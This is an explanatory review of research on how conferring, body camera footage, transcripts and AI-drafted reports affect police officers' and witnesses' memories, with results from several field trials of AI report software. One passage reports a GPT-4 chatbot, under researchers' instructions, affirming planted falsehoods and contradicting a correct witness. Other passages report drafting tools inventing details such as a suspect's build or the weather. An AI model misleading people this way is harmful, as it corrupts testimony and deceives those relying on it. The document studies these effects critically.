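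Giving an early account seems to protect a witness's memory as well as record it. In experiments that Hope and Gabbert review, people who had completed the booklet were less likely to adopt misinformation they met afterwards. Someone who has already made an effort to remember is probably more likely to notice when a later version differs. But Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found the opposite in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*. Answering questions about an event may make people pay closer attention to whatever they read about it next. Even if early recall does make witnesses more suggestible, investigators would still have the first account on paper.

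### Officers who confer before writing

Officers are witnesses too, and they often write from memory and notes at the end of a shift, with colleagues nearby who were at the same incident. *Postincident conferring by law enforcement officers* (Hope, Gabbert and Fraser, 2013) tested how talking with those colleagues affects officers' statements. The researchers put 300 armed officers through a staged crime and let some of them talk in their teams while writing their statements.

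Discussion made the officers' statements neither better nor worse overall. Nearly half of the errors that one officer mentioned in discussion turned up in at least one teammate's statement, but accuracy could stay the same because officers also corrected some of each other's mistakes. Officers who conferred were more confident in their accounts but no more accurate.

In other teams, each officer wrote a statement alone, then conferred with colleagues and could revise it. Of these officers, 59 percent made changes, but none adopted a colleague's error. This is the strongest evidence in the police research for getting an officer's own account before they confer. However, it comes from one experiment, which tested only errors that colleagues happened to make. A well-written document might also be more persuasive than a colleague's spoken remark.

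Dutch officers often sign a single report together. In *Writing Alone or Together*, Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and van Koppen (2018) had 86 of them, working in pairs, arrest a man in a parked car during a training exercise. Pairs who wrote separately reported 127 different details between them. Pairs who wrote one report together included 91, 28 percent fewer, and about the same proportion of the details was wrong.

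The pairs who had written separately then produced a joint report. Only 3.9 percent of the details in it were wrong, compared with 7.1 percent when pairs wrote together from the start. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because this was their second attempt. These joint reports averaged only 87 details, and much of what the officers had remembered appeared only in their separate reports. Both officers could consult their own reports while writing, but the researchers had told them not to copy the earlier text word for word, which may account for some of the loss.

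Vredeveldt and colleagues also recorded the conversations. They classed a remark as "reformulation" when one officer rephrased what the other had said without changing its content. Their example is an officer turning "We made him sit" into "We brought him to the ground in a controlled manner", though a defence lawyer might argue that this does change the content.

### Officers who watch their video

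Police and civil liberties groups have argued for a decade about whether officers should watch their body camera footage before writing a report or giving a statement. The Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* reviews six experiments by teams led by Dawes, Adams, Blaskovits, Vredeveldt, Boivin and Pezdek. Only the virtual reality experiment by Adams and colleagues didn't use officers or recruits.

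| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes, 2015 | 11 officers | The same report before and after watching | Officers corrected errors, on average 5.4 moderate and 0.9 major ones |
| Adams, 2020 | 97 students | Watching or not, with or without a first statement | More detail and fewer errors, but a smaller share of details the camera had missed |
| Blaskovits, 2020 | 51 officers | Watching before writing, or not | More detail, with no significant difference in accuracy |
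| Vredeveldt, 2021 | 102 officers | Watching before writing, or writing first and then revising | No significant difference at first; revised reports were fuller and more accurate than their first versions |
| Boivin and Gendron, 2022 | 362 recruits | No camera, a camera, or a camera and a chance to watch | Fewer factual errors |
| Pezdek, 2022 | 61 officers | Answering questions twice, with or without watching in between | More accurate answers, but more new details and more lost ones |

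None of these experiments found that watching footage made reports less accurate overall. But Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy*, which presents the civil rights case for restricting the practice, states that unrestricted viewing reduces the accuracy of officers' reports. If accuracy means agreement with what happened, the experiments suggest the opposite. The claim makes more sense if accuracy means agreement with what the officer perceived, which is harder to measure.

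The size of the benefit is less certain. The Department of Justice says the 11 officers in the Dawes experiment corrected all their errors after watching, but Adams and colleagues say some errors remained. The experiment also had no comparison group, and the officers had only 15 minutes to forget anything before their first report.

Most of the lost details were things the camera missed. In virtual reality, the students' heads pointed 38 degrees away from their chests on average, so they often looked at things their chest cameras didn't record. The University of Sydney (2020) reports that one participant described a drug deal in a first statement, then deleted every mention of it after watching footage that didn't show it. Adams and colleagues had expected a first statement to protect such details, but participants who wrote one still removed some of them when they revised it.

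The text doesn't show why the participant cut the drug deal. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, in *Allow officers to watch BWC footage after writing an initial report*, describe several possibilities. Watching one part of an event can make other parts harder to remember, a process called retrieval-induced forgetting. An officer who sees one of two getaway cars on the video may describe it well and forget the other. Source confusion can also make officers believe they noticed something at the scene when they only saw it on the screen. Or they may remember well but leave out anything the footage doesn't support, so nobody can accuse them of a mistake.

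Officers have reason to fear such accusations, because a discrepancy between report and footage can look like a lie and damage their credibility on the witness stand, according to the Department of Justice. Anderson (2025) writes that police do not consider a report suspicious if it matches the footage perfectly, though such a match could suggest that the officer is covering something up.

The Pezdek experiment is the only one of the six designed to test officers' memory directly. Officers went through two scenarios in a shooting simulator and answered questions about each immediately and again later. Before the second set of questions, some watched the video of one scenario. Their answers about that scenario became more accurate, but they also dropped more of what they had first remembered and added more that was new. Their memory of their own state of mind also changed, and no video can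 show whether that change was a correction. Watching the video several times brought no further improvement.

### How a transcript changes what people hear

A misleading text can also change what people hear if the recording is poor. Speech in noisy audio is often ambiguous, and listeners use their expectations to decide which words they are hearing. If they have just read a transcript, they expect to hear its words. Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician (a specialist in speech sounds), has studied this in recordings from criminal cases.

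In 1994, David Bain made an emergency call in New Zealand after the killing of his family. Years later, police believed they could hear the words "I shot the prick" in a breathy part of the call. The country's Supreme Court kept this interpretation from the jury at Bain's 2009 retrial, which ended in acquittal. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a crisis call*, played the recording to members of the public. Listeners seldom heard the supposed confession until someone suggested it. Many then did, and some still heard it after learning of reasons to doubt it.

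Fraser argues that giving jurors a police transcript to "assist" them with an unclear recording can mislead them, even if they know the transcript may be wrong. They hear the words they have read and believe they have checked the transcript. The risk is much smaller with clear audio, because an obviously wrong transcript will clash with what people hear.

Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) gave people an officer's report and body camera footage of an encounter with a citizen. The more strongly participants identified with the police, the more they recalled information that matched the report. According to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, false reports led some people to remember things that never happened, even though they had seen the video.

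This weakens an obvious safeguard against bad transcripts, which is to replay the recording. Suppose speech recognition software has turned "I couldn't really see" into "I could really see". An officer who replays that part to check, with a bus passing on the recording and the wrong words on the screen, may well hear "could". Someone who listened before reading the transcript would be better placed to judge.

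### Does watching correct a memory or replace it?

The effect of later material on memory depends partly on its accuracy. Loftus and colleagues point out that accurate information can improve people's memory reports, just as misinformation can damage them. A video is usually accurate about what it shows, which is probably why watching helped in most of the experiments. There is no reason to expect a mistaken colleague or a faulty transcript to help in the same way.

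Even accurate material can contaminate a memory, because a court may need to know what the officer perceived as well as what happened. The Department of Justice gives the example of an officer who reports firing three shots when the video shows six. Investigators should believe the video about the number of shots, but they need the answer "three" to understand what the officer experienced, and an officer who has watched the video may no longer give it. American courts focus on the officer's perspective because of *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the Supreme Court also ruled out judging force with hindsight.

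An accurate recording may be even harder to resist than a false statement. Someone who has read about a brown jacket may notice that this detail doesn't fit and reject it. But if the footage shows a gun that the officer missed, the gun really was there, and the officer has no cue that a "memory" of seeing it is false. The officer may then sincerely give the gun as the reason for firing. A dishonest officer could knowingly give the same false reason, and investigators would have trouble telling the two apart.

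Pezdek (2023), in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, a presentation on the San Francisco police's website, compares this to telling a fingerprint examiner that the suspect's DNA was at the scene before asking whether the print matches. The examiner's answer may be correct, but it is no longer independent evidence. Pezdek adds that a perfect match between an officer's memory and the video should arouse suspicion. In two other experiments, Pezdek and colleagues found many differences between what officers remembered of a simulated shooting and what civilians remembered after watching the video, which supports the view that footage is a poor substitute for the officer's perspective.

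Supporters of letting officers watch the video first have a reasonable case too. Stress impairs memory, the recording is often the best evidence of what happened, and a jury may mistake an honest error for a lie. In *Let police officers see the video first*, Broadmeadow (2026) recalls incidents from 20 years in a Rhode Island police department after which the first question was "whether I had actually done what I was sure I had done". Supporters also note that investigators have long used photographs and visits to the scene to help witnesses remember. Those aids can also contaminate memory, so the comparison doesn't show that watching the video is harmless.

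Most of these benefits don't require officers to watch first. In the Vredeveldt experiment, officers who wrote first and then revised improved their reports, and their original accounts still existed. Farber (2024), reviewing the research from a legal perspective, also favours writing first. The Adams experiment shows why it matters to keep the first version, because a department that stored only the revised report would lose much of what the procedure was meant to preserve.

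It is well established that watching a video makes reports more like the video, but it is less clear whether it permanently replaces the officer's own memory. Most of the experiments measured what people wrote, and a participant who deletes a drug deal from a report may still remember it. The Department of Justice found only one experiment that tested officers' memory directly, and it retested them after only a short time.

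American police departments have moved towards having officers write their account before they watch the footage, but mainly for shootings and other serious incidents. In surveys by the Police Executive Research Forum, a research organisation for police leaders, the share of agencies that let officers watch footage before making a statement about such incidents fell from about 92 percent to 56 percent in ten years. The Major Cities Chiefs Association still recommended watching first in May 2024. For routine reports there has been almost no change. Among agencies that received federal money for cameras between 2015 and 2020, between 89 and 99 percent let officers watch footage before writing these reports, depending on the year.

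A routine report may therefore contain less independent recollection than a judge assumes, even if no software helped write it. But many officers who are allowed to watch their footage presumably don't do so for a shoplifting case, because it takes time. Drafting software removes that obstacle, since the officer has to open the draft to submit the report.

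## How AI-written drafts affect memory

Unlike body camera footage, an AI-written draft can contain misheard words or invented gestures, which the officer may then remember as real. Psychologists have only recently begun to study how AI-written text affects memory, and so far they have tested members of the public, not officers reading drafts of their own reports.

### A false report of a domestic violence incident

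*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the situation of an officer with a faulty draft. Its 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report about it that was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

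The misinformation significantly impaired people's memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it. Everyone had started from an accurate summary, and the comparison group also read an AI-generated report, so a day's forgetting or the style of AI writing can't easily explain the difference. The effect on perceptions could matter as much as the effect on memory, because police in domestic violence cases often have to decide which of two people was the aggressor, and a few wrong details could change that decision.

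Both effects were stronger in people who identified strongly with the police. Jones, Crozier and Strange found a similar pattern in 2017, when they paired an officer's false report with body camera footage, and Strange worked on both studies. These findings may not mean that officers are especially at risk, even though they presumably identify with the police more than most people do. The participants were reading about an incident that had nothing to do with them, and those who identified with the police may simply have trusted a police report more. For an officer reading a draft of his or her own report, trust in the software may matter more than loyalty to the police.

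Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report, and watching body camera footage of the incident. Their journal article calls these "largely effective" at reducing the impact of the misinformation. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, the same team's poster for a May 2026 psychology convention, describes the protection as "partial". Both descriptions can be true, but a police department should plan for partial protection. An error that survives a deliberate search is also more dangerous in one respect, because the officer can honestly say that he or she checked.

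Searching for errors can't help someone whose memory has already changed, and footage can't correct a claim about something the camera missed. Watching footage may also lead people to delete correct details, as Adams and colleagues found.

Looking for errors is still likely to work better than reading a general warning. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Warning people beforehand made them trust AI text less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, and a simple disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the misinformation afterwards did reduce its influence. The experiments tested reasoning, not memory, but their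 results fit the older findings on warnings to witnesses.

### Chatbots that confirm a wrong answer

An earlier experiment, on software that questions witnesses, found an apparently larger effect under more artificial conditions. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short break, three quarters of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

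Some participants answered these questions on an online form, some in a chat with a fixed script, and others in a chat with a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test about the video, and almost all took it again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group reported as true.

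| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the scripted chatbot did not distort memory significantly more than the form, so the chat format probably mattered less than GPT-4's comments. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer was "in line with the evidence", usually with some elaboration. When one participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo, GPT-4 replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

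Chan and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of their view that sycophancy is a critical factor in the chatbot's influence. GPT-4 was following an instruction to confirm planted errors, and in the exchange about the tattoo it contradicted a user who was right. The experiment did show that a chatbot that sounds confident and appears to have access to the evidence can mislead a witness, but it didn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would behave this way.

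People who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, while confidence in true memories was similar in all the groups. A week later the GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories, but the gap in the rate of false memories had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group's rate had nearly doubled. The memory test may have contributed to that increase. Its questions included false details, such as a robber with a tattoo, so even the control group had encountered some of them by the end of the first day.

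Axon's software now shows officers a list of suggested details before it writes a report, and this list could introduce leading questions. A request to describe the suspect's weapon presupposes a weapon, just as the question about the security camera presupposed a car. Asking officers to describe anything in the suspect's hands would avoid that assumption.

Most drafting software gives the officer a text to read, though, and the evidence that reading AI text creates false memories is weaker than the evidence that conversation does. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, compared the two. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read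 a summary of it by GPT-4o, others discussed it with the model, and the rest did neither. The summaries and conversations either kept to the facts or included misinformation. The misleading conversation produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest versions, a difference that could have been due to chance.

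A draft report is more like that summary than like a conversation, so the result is mildly reassuring. But each group had only 36 people, which makes a modest effect hard to detect, and they took the test while the article was still fresh in their minds. Spearing and colleagues had a much larger sample and waited a day before showing people the misleading report. A longer delay generally makes people more open to misinformation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

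Software can also help a witness remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) reports an experiment in which 90 people acted as witnesses to an event. Ten minutes afterwards, a third answered brief questions from a chatbot, a third answered a human interviewer, and the rest gave no early account. A week later, everyone had a full interview in person. The chatbot group recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 52 for the group first questioned by a person and 38 for the group that gave no early account. The chatbot group was also slightly more accurate than the group that gave no early account (89 percent against 85).

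The human interviewer did about as well as the chatbot, so the benefit probably came from recalling the event early. Dando and Adam designed the chatbot to ask straightforward questions and store the answers. It did not write the account for witnesses or tell them whether their answers were correct.

### Writing a statement with GPT-4

An officer who uses a general chatbot may both recall events and read the chatbot's text in the same session. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, studied this combination in 28 people recruited through a university network. The participants watched a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery in a convenience store. The video is hard to follow. A person in a helmet comes in, people drop to the floor and a yellow liquid spills, but no weapon is clearly visible. Fifteen minutes later, the participants used GPT-4 to help them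 write a witness statement, and an hour after that they answered 50 factual questions about the video.

Thirteen people used standard GPT-4. The other 15 used a version with instructions based on official guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses. If someone mentioned a vehicle, for example, this version was supposed to ask what colour it was rather than whether it was red. The two groups' memory scores were nearly identical, at 24.23 and 24.20 out of 50.

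The group with the ordinary version viewed the intruder less favourably than the guided group did, with a score of 8.15 compared with 10.00 on a scale from 3 to 21. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 4.3 percent of the time, just under the usual threshold of 5 percent. But Zhou and colleagues compared four kinds of impression, including how violent the event seemed and how clear it was. Even if GPT-4's instructions affected none of them, four independent comparisons would produce at least one result under the threshold about 19 percent of the time.

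A more serious problem is that nobody in the main study wrote a statement without GPT-4, so the study cannot show whether the ordinary version hardened people's views of the intruder or the guided version softened them. The equal memory scores do not show that GPT-4 is harmless either, because it could have damaged or helped both groups' memories equally. Zhou and colleagues included a condition without GPT-4 in a pilot and found that people's recall kept changing even when nobody intervened, so some of what looks like an effect of the software might have happened anyway. They also gave no memory test before the writing began, because they worried that the test itself would affect people's memories.

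The interviews are more informative than the scores. Participants with the ordinary version noticed when GPT-4 mentioned voices, because the video was silent. They were much less sure about the number of people or the colour of their clothes. One participant said of some added details, "I wasn't too sure, I just didn't know how to correct it".

Even careful questions may have pushed people towards more definite statements. One participant in the guided group was inclined to write that a person had possibly fallen, but changed this to "a person wearing black pants fell" after GPT-4 asked for details. The question may have brought back a real memory or prompted a guess. Another participant in that group said "I just assumed that I was right for the moment" because GPT-4 had not objected to an answer, although GPT-4 had not seen the video and could not have known whether the answer was right.

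### Whether co-writing changes opinions

Police reports contain judgements as well as facts, such as that a man was aggressive or that force was necessary. Experiments on political and social questions suggest that a writing assistant can change both what people write and what they think. In one experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society while a model based on GPT-3 suggested slanted sentences. Their own attitudes shifted toward the suggestions, often without their noticing. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a more recent study in which biased suggestions also swayed users' beliefs.

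*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens by reanalysing 1,291 writing sessions from the Jakesch experiment. People who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it. This held even when the researchers excluded text that people had accepted directly from the model, so the suggestions also affected what people typed themselves.

The researchers then had 19 other people do a similar task and interviewed them while replaying each session on screen. Suggestions appeared whenever someone paused to think, and people switched from thinking about what to say to deciding whether they agreed with the suggested sentence. One explained that this took less effort than coming up with something. Many accepted sentences that merely did not contradict their views. A participant who had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media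 ended up criticising it, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could change the text later.

The same habit could affect an officer reading a draft. To answer "What did his hand do?", the officer has to recall the movement, but to approve a drafted sentence, the officer only has to find nothing in it that conflicts with what they remember. Someone who saw a hand move near a waistband might well accept "he reached into his waistband". This is an inference from a quite different task, in which the suggestions were deliberately one-sided, came from an old model and interrupted people as they wrote. People's opinions may also be easier to shift than their memories of something they saw.

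People who write their own version first may still adopt the machine's. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. For each question, a current chatbot model then wrote its own paragraph based on the writer's numerical rating of agreement, bullet points or full text. The writers had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

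Readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, thought the writers sounded more confident and more extreme in the AI-assisted versions. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a second study, warning writers that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the text.

Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to readers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. Their most useful finding for police reports is that people who had just written their views in their own words usually endorsed a version that represented them differently. An officer who first writes down what they remember may therefore still sign the draft's account because it reads better. The comparison is imperfect because a political paragraph has no recording to contradict it and the writers faced no consequences for a careless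 choice.

### How far the findings apply to officers

Most of these participants had only read about an event or watched a short clip, whereas an officer was at the scene. An arrest also leaves memories of physical effort, fear and decisions, which a draft may displace less easily than the memory of a sentence read the day before. But an officer who was concentrating on a suspect's hands may have no memory of the suspect's shoes or a bystander's words, and the draft may be the officer's only source for those details.

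The effect of a first reading may be smaller than in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, because Draft One can produce a narrative within minutes of the recording's upload, when the officer's memory is much fresher than that of someone who read a summary the day before. Their design is closer to what happens before a trial, when an officer whose memory has faded rereads the report to prepare for testimony. If an error has survived until then, the officer may remember much less to check it against.

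Nobody in these experiments had to sign a statement that could end their career or lead to a perjury charge if it was false. That risk might make officers read more carefully, and the error-search results suggest that careful reading helps. But it can't help someone who sincerely remembers the false detail, and it may also make officers reluctant to change words that the software misheard.

Experience could make officers better or worse at catching errors in a draft. They know how arrests usually go, which may help them spot an implausible sentence but may also make a plausible one feel familiar. After several months with the software, they may get better at finding its mistakes, or they may stop looking because most drafts have been fine.

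The experiments with planted errors measure how reading a false detail affects memory, not how many false details real drafts contain. If a department's software makes few mistakes, memory contamination might be low overall, even if officers believed every mistake.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have put officers through an event, given them an AI-written draft of their own report and then tested their memories. It would not be difficult to design. Officers wearing body cameras would respond to a staged incident, with actors and a second set of cameras to establish what happened. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of four groups:

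- officers who write the report themselves, without footage or a draft
- officers who edit and sign an accurate draft
- officers who edit and sign a draft with a few plausible errors
- officers who record their own recollection first, then edit and sign the draft with errors

Some of the errors should concern things the cameras missed, such as where a suspect was looking, because no one can use the recording to correct those later. The officers should sign the report under their department's normal rules and believe a supervisor will review it. The researchers would then need to test memory separately from the report, since an officer may leave a sentence in without believing it. For each detail, they could ask whether the officer remembers seeing or hearing it at the scene, remembers it only from the draft, or doesn't know.

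The study would have to be fairly large. If 10 percent of officers who wrote their own reports falsely remembered a particular detail, compared with 20 percent of those who had read it in a draft, researchers would need about 200 officers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors in each draft would reduce that number. Hope and colleagues put 300 armed officers through a staged crime for their study of conferring, so a study on this scale seems feasible.

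The researchers should test the officers again several months later, after half of them have reread their signed reports as they would before a trial. If the officers who reread a faulty report remember more of its errors as things they saw than the others do, the main danger to testimony may come from rereading the report, long after it was drafted.

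## Can the signing officer catch the errors?

The companies defend AI-drafted reports mainly by saying that a person checks and signs every one. In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, an Axon spokesperson says an officer has to edit, review and approve every report, and that this ensures "both accuracy and accountability". In Fresno, California, officers finish each report by ticking a box to say they are willing to testify to its accuracy, according to the local radio station KVPR (2024).

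A signature establishes who is responsible for the report, but it makes the report more accurate only if the officer finds the mistakes. To find them, the officer needs time, a reason to look, a memory that the draft hasn't altered and, for many details, access to the recording.

### What a careful check requires

The Oklahoma City sergeant who tried Draft One after a search with a police dog could have written the report himself in 30 to 45 minutes. The search lasted nearly an hour, so checking the draft against the whole recording would have taken longer. An officer who wants to save time has to check mainly from memory and replay only the passages that look doubtful, so plausible mistakes may never be checked against the recording.

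According to Fortune (2024), the sergeant called the draft "100% accurate", though it included a car colour he did not remember hearing. He may have been right, but he could not have confirmed the colour from memory.

Memory is also less dependable once the officer has read the draft. Looking for errors and watching footage only partly protected memory in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, the criminologist Ian Adams says that officers will probably remember less of a report they reviewed than of one they wrote. Another speaker, the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn, fears that an officer under cross-examination will one day disown a passage on the grounds that the AI wrote it and the officer only signed it.

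Officers can check what people said by playing the recording, but only if their department allows it. They can't use it to establish what happened outside the camera's view.

A false report can end an officer's career, so officers have good reason to look for mistakes, but they have more reason to correct the ones that hurt them. Suppose a set of drafts contains ten errors, five that favour the officer and five that hurt the officer. If the officer catches four of the harmful errors and two of the favourable ones, the signed reports contain one error against the officer and three in the officer's favour. This can happen even if the software has no slant and the officer is honest, because people question a sentence that makes them look bad sooner than one that matches their own view of events.

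Some errors should be easy to catch. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI. According to Criminal Legal News, their memo cited a report in which Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a scene. Whoever signs a report normally knows which colleagues were there, but a changed verb or a missing "I think" is much harder to notice.

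### How much time the software saves

The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, took part in the first randomised trial of Draft One in spring 2024. For *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the software and 43 to write reports as usual. They used timestamps from the department's records system to measure how long each of 755 reports had been open before the officer submitted it.

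Axon's launch publicity quoted an officer from a department testing the product, who reported an 82 percent cut in writing time. EFF cites a lower claim by Axon, that the software halves writing time. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some vendors have claimed savings of 80 to 90 percent.

In Manchester, the officers with the software took about 30 minutes less per report on average, but the margin of error runs from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The average is so uncertain because a few reports apparently stayed open for a very long time. The researchers had expected a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, but it was over 500. Their analysis on a logarithmic scale is more useful because it gives extreme cases less weight. On that scale, the saving was 2 percent, with a margin of error from about 20 percent faster to 20 percent slower. That rules out the advertised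 savings for this department and this early version of the product, but not a saving of eight minutes on a typical 43-minute report.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, so a machine-written draft replaced less of their work. The narrative is also only part of a report. Officers must enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they seized, which Draft One did not do for them.

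The trial did not record how officers spent their time. They may have checked the drafts carefully enough to use up any time saved on writing, which would help accuracy. Or they may have skimmed the drafts and spent most of their time on data entry, as before.

Officers' impressions don't establish whether the software saves time. For *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025), the same team surveyed the officers and their supervisors after the trial. Of the officers who had used the software, 48 percent said it saved time. But users' ratings of its speed, usefulness and effect on quality did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group, so at least some of the users' enthusiasm may have come from their expectations. In the podcast, Ian Adams treats the 48 percent as mistaken. That goes too far, because an average saving near zero is compatible with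 some officers gaining time and others losing it.

Manchester decided not to buy the product. According to Adams, the quote for Draft One alone came to about 11 percent of what the department had left after paying its staff.

Anchorage, Alaska, reached the same decision in late 2024 after a free 90-day trial. Deputy chief Gina Burington told the city assembly that the department had hoped for significant time savings but had not found them (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). Reviewing the drafts took up time that officers had saved on writing, and they also had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. Burington gave no measurements, so this is weaker evidence than the Manchester trial, but it suggests that officers were reading and correcting the drafts. The department later adopted another AI tool, which searches investigative data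 such as recorded jail calls (KTOO, *Anchorage police adopt AI to analyze investigative data*).

In Fresno, by contrast, a sergeant told KVPR that officers reported saving as much as 20 or 30 minutes per report. The department had by then used AI for more than 2,000 reports, all on misdemeanours, but had not formally analysed the savings. Its chief later estimated them at 20 percent but acknowledged that there was no scientific way to calculate the figure, according to Gov1's *Can AI help police do their jobs?*. Departments differ in their templates, cases and records systems, so Fresno may have saved time where Manchester did not. But a department that measures only speed can't tell whether its officers have become faster at writing or have stopped checking the drafts.

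### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

In a British trial, both the officer and the witness checked each draft. Hertfordshire Constabulary, a police force north of London, interviews some victims of domestic abuse by video call. Its prototype software, ADA, transcribed the call and drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer then corrected the draft, and the witness read and signed it.

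*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that the work took longer with ADA. In cases that led to an investigation, calls lasted 6 minutes longer and the paperwork took 48 minutes longer. For calls that did not involve a crime, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. Across all calls, the evaluators estimated an extra 18.5 minutes per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift.

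These numbers come from the force's own data on a small number of ADA cases, with no statistical test, and the officers were helping to develop a first version that had many faults. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird point out that a longer call may mean the officer took more care over the interview. The result is therefore weak evidence of how fast a mature product would be, but it does show how much work can remain after a machine produces a complete-looking document in three minutes.

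Besides the invented woman with brown hair, the log of ADA's errors included these additions:

- a man's "stocky build" and "known history of violence", neither of which came up in the interview
- a time of around 18:00 for a threat, when the witness had given no time
- clear weather on the days of the incidents, and no obstructions to the witness's view

The weather and the view would matter to a court deciding how far to trust an identification. Milne and colleagues found that a British officer had added a similar assurance about a witness's view by hand, so the sentence would look normal to someone who had read many statements. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird note that catching such additions depends partly on the interviewer's memory. Here, the officer would have to remember that the witness said nothing about the weather, which is harder than remembering something the witness did say.

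The officers described correcting other faults. They replaced words the witness would not have used, such as "insidious", removed people and places unrelated to the offence, and put jumbled events back in order. A reader can see most of these problems in the draft itself, but an invented time of day reads just like a real one.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird mostly compared statements from different interviews, but they also print extracts from two versions of the same interview, one by an officer and one by ADA. In the officer's version, a man knocks the phone out of the witness's hand while she is calling the emergency services. In ADA's version, he takes the phone from her hand and disconnects the call. The evaluators do not establish which is right. They doubt that an officer under time pressure would check ADA's text, and suggest that a diligent one might want to rework half of it.

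One officer argued that a statement should never misrepresent the witness, because both the officer and the witness read it before the witness signs. The witness is a valuable second reader, which an American arrest report lacks because nobody asks the suspect to approve it. But although the force intended officers to stay in contact with the witness until the statement was signed, in practice they were ending the call and finishing the statement later. Some interviewees also described an extra check later in the process that was not in the official procedure, which suggests that not everyone was content to rely on the officer and the witness.

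### When supervisors review the report

In most American departments, a supervisor reads the report after the officer signs it. But a supervisor who has only the text will mostly notice what is unclear, implausible or missing by the department's usual standards, so a plausible error that the officer missed will probably get past the supervisor too.

In 2026, Adams and colleagues tested how experienced reviewers judge these reports. The 92 reviewers were officers ranked sergeant or above who had been approving reports for almost 22 years on average. They gave 354 ratings to 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that published Stanley's white paper, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80.

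The reviewers did no better than chance at telling which reports were AI-assisted. They approved about 22 percent of the reports in both groups, which is close to earlier estimates of how many reports pass on the first attempt in real departments. So these supervisors were not approving reports automatically, but they sent back the AI-assisted ones no more often than the others, even though they rated them as less complete. The study had only 20 AI-assisted reports, so it could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points in approval.

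The groups' reports did not differ reliably in overall quality, but the AI-assisted reports scored lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 3.8 percent of the time. Adams told the ACLU that the drop was equivalent to moving a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile of perceived accuracy.

Neither Adams's summary nor the ACLU's article mentions the reviewers watching any footage. Without it, they could judge only how accurate a report seemed, from signs such as contradictions, vague passages or details that didn't fit. A false but consistent report could therefore score higher than a true account of a strange event. The lower ratings are a reason to compare these reports with their recordings, but they don't show that the AI-assisted reports contained more errors.

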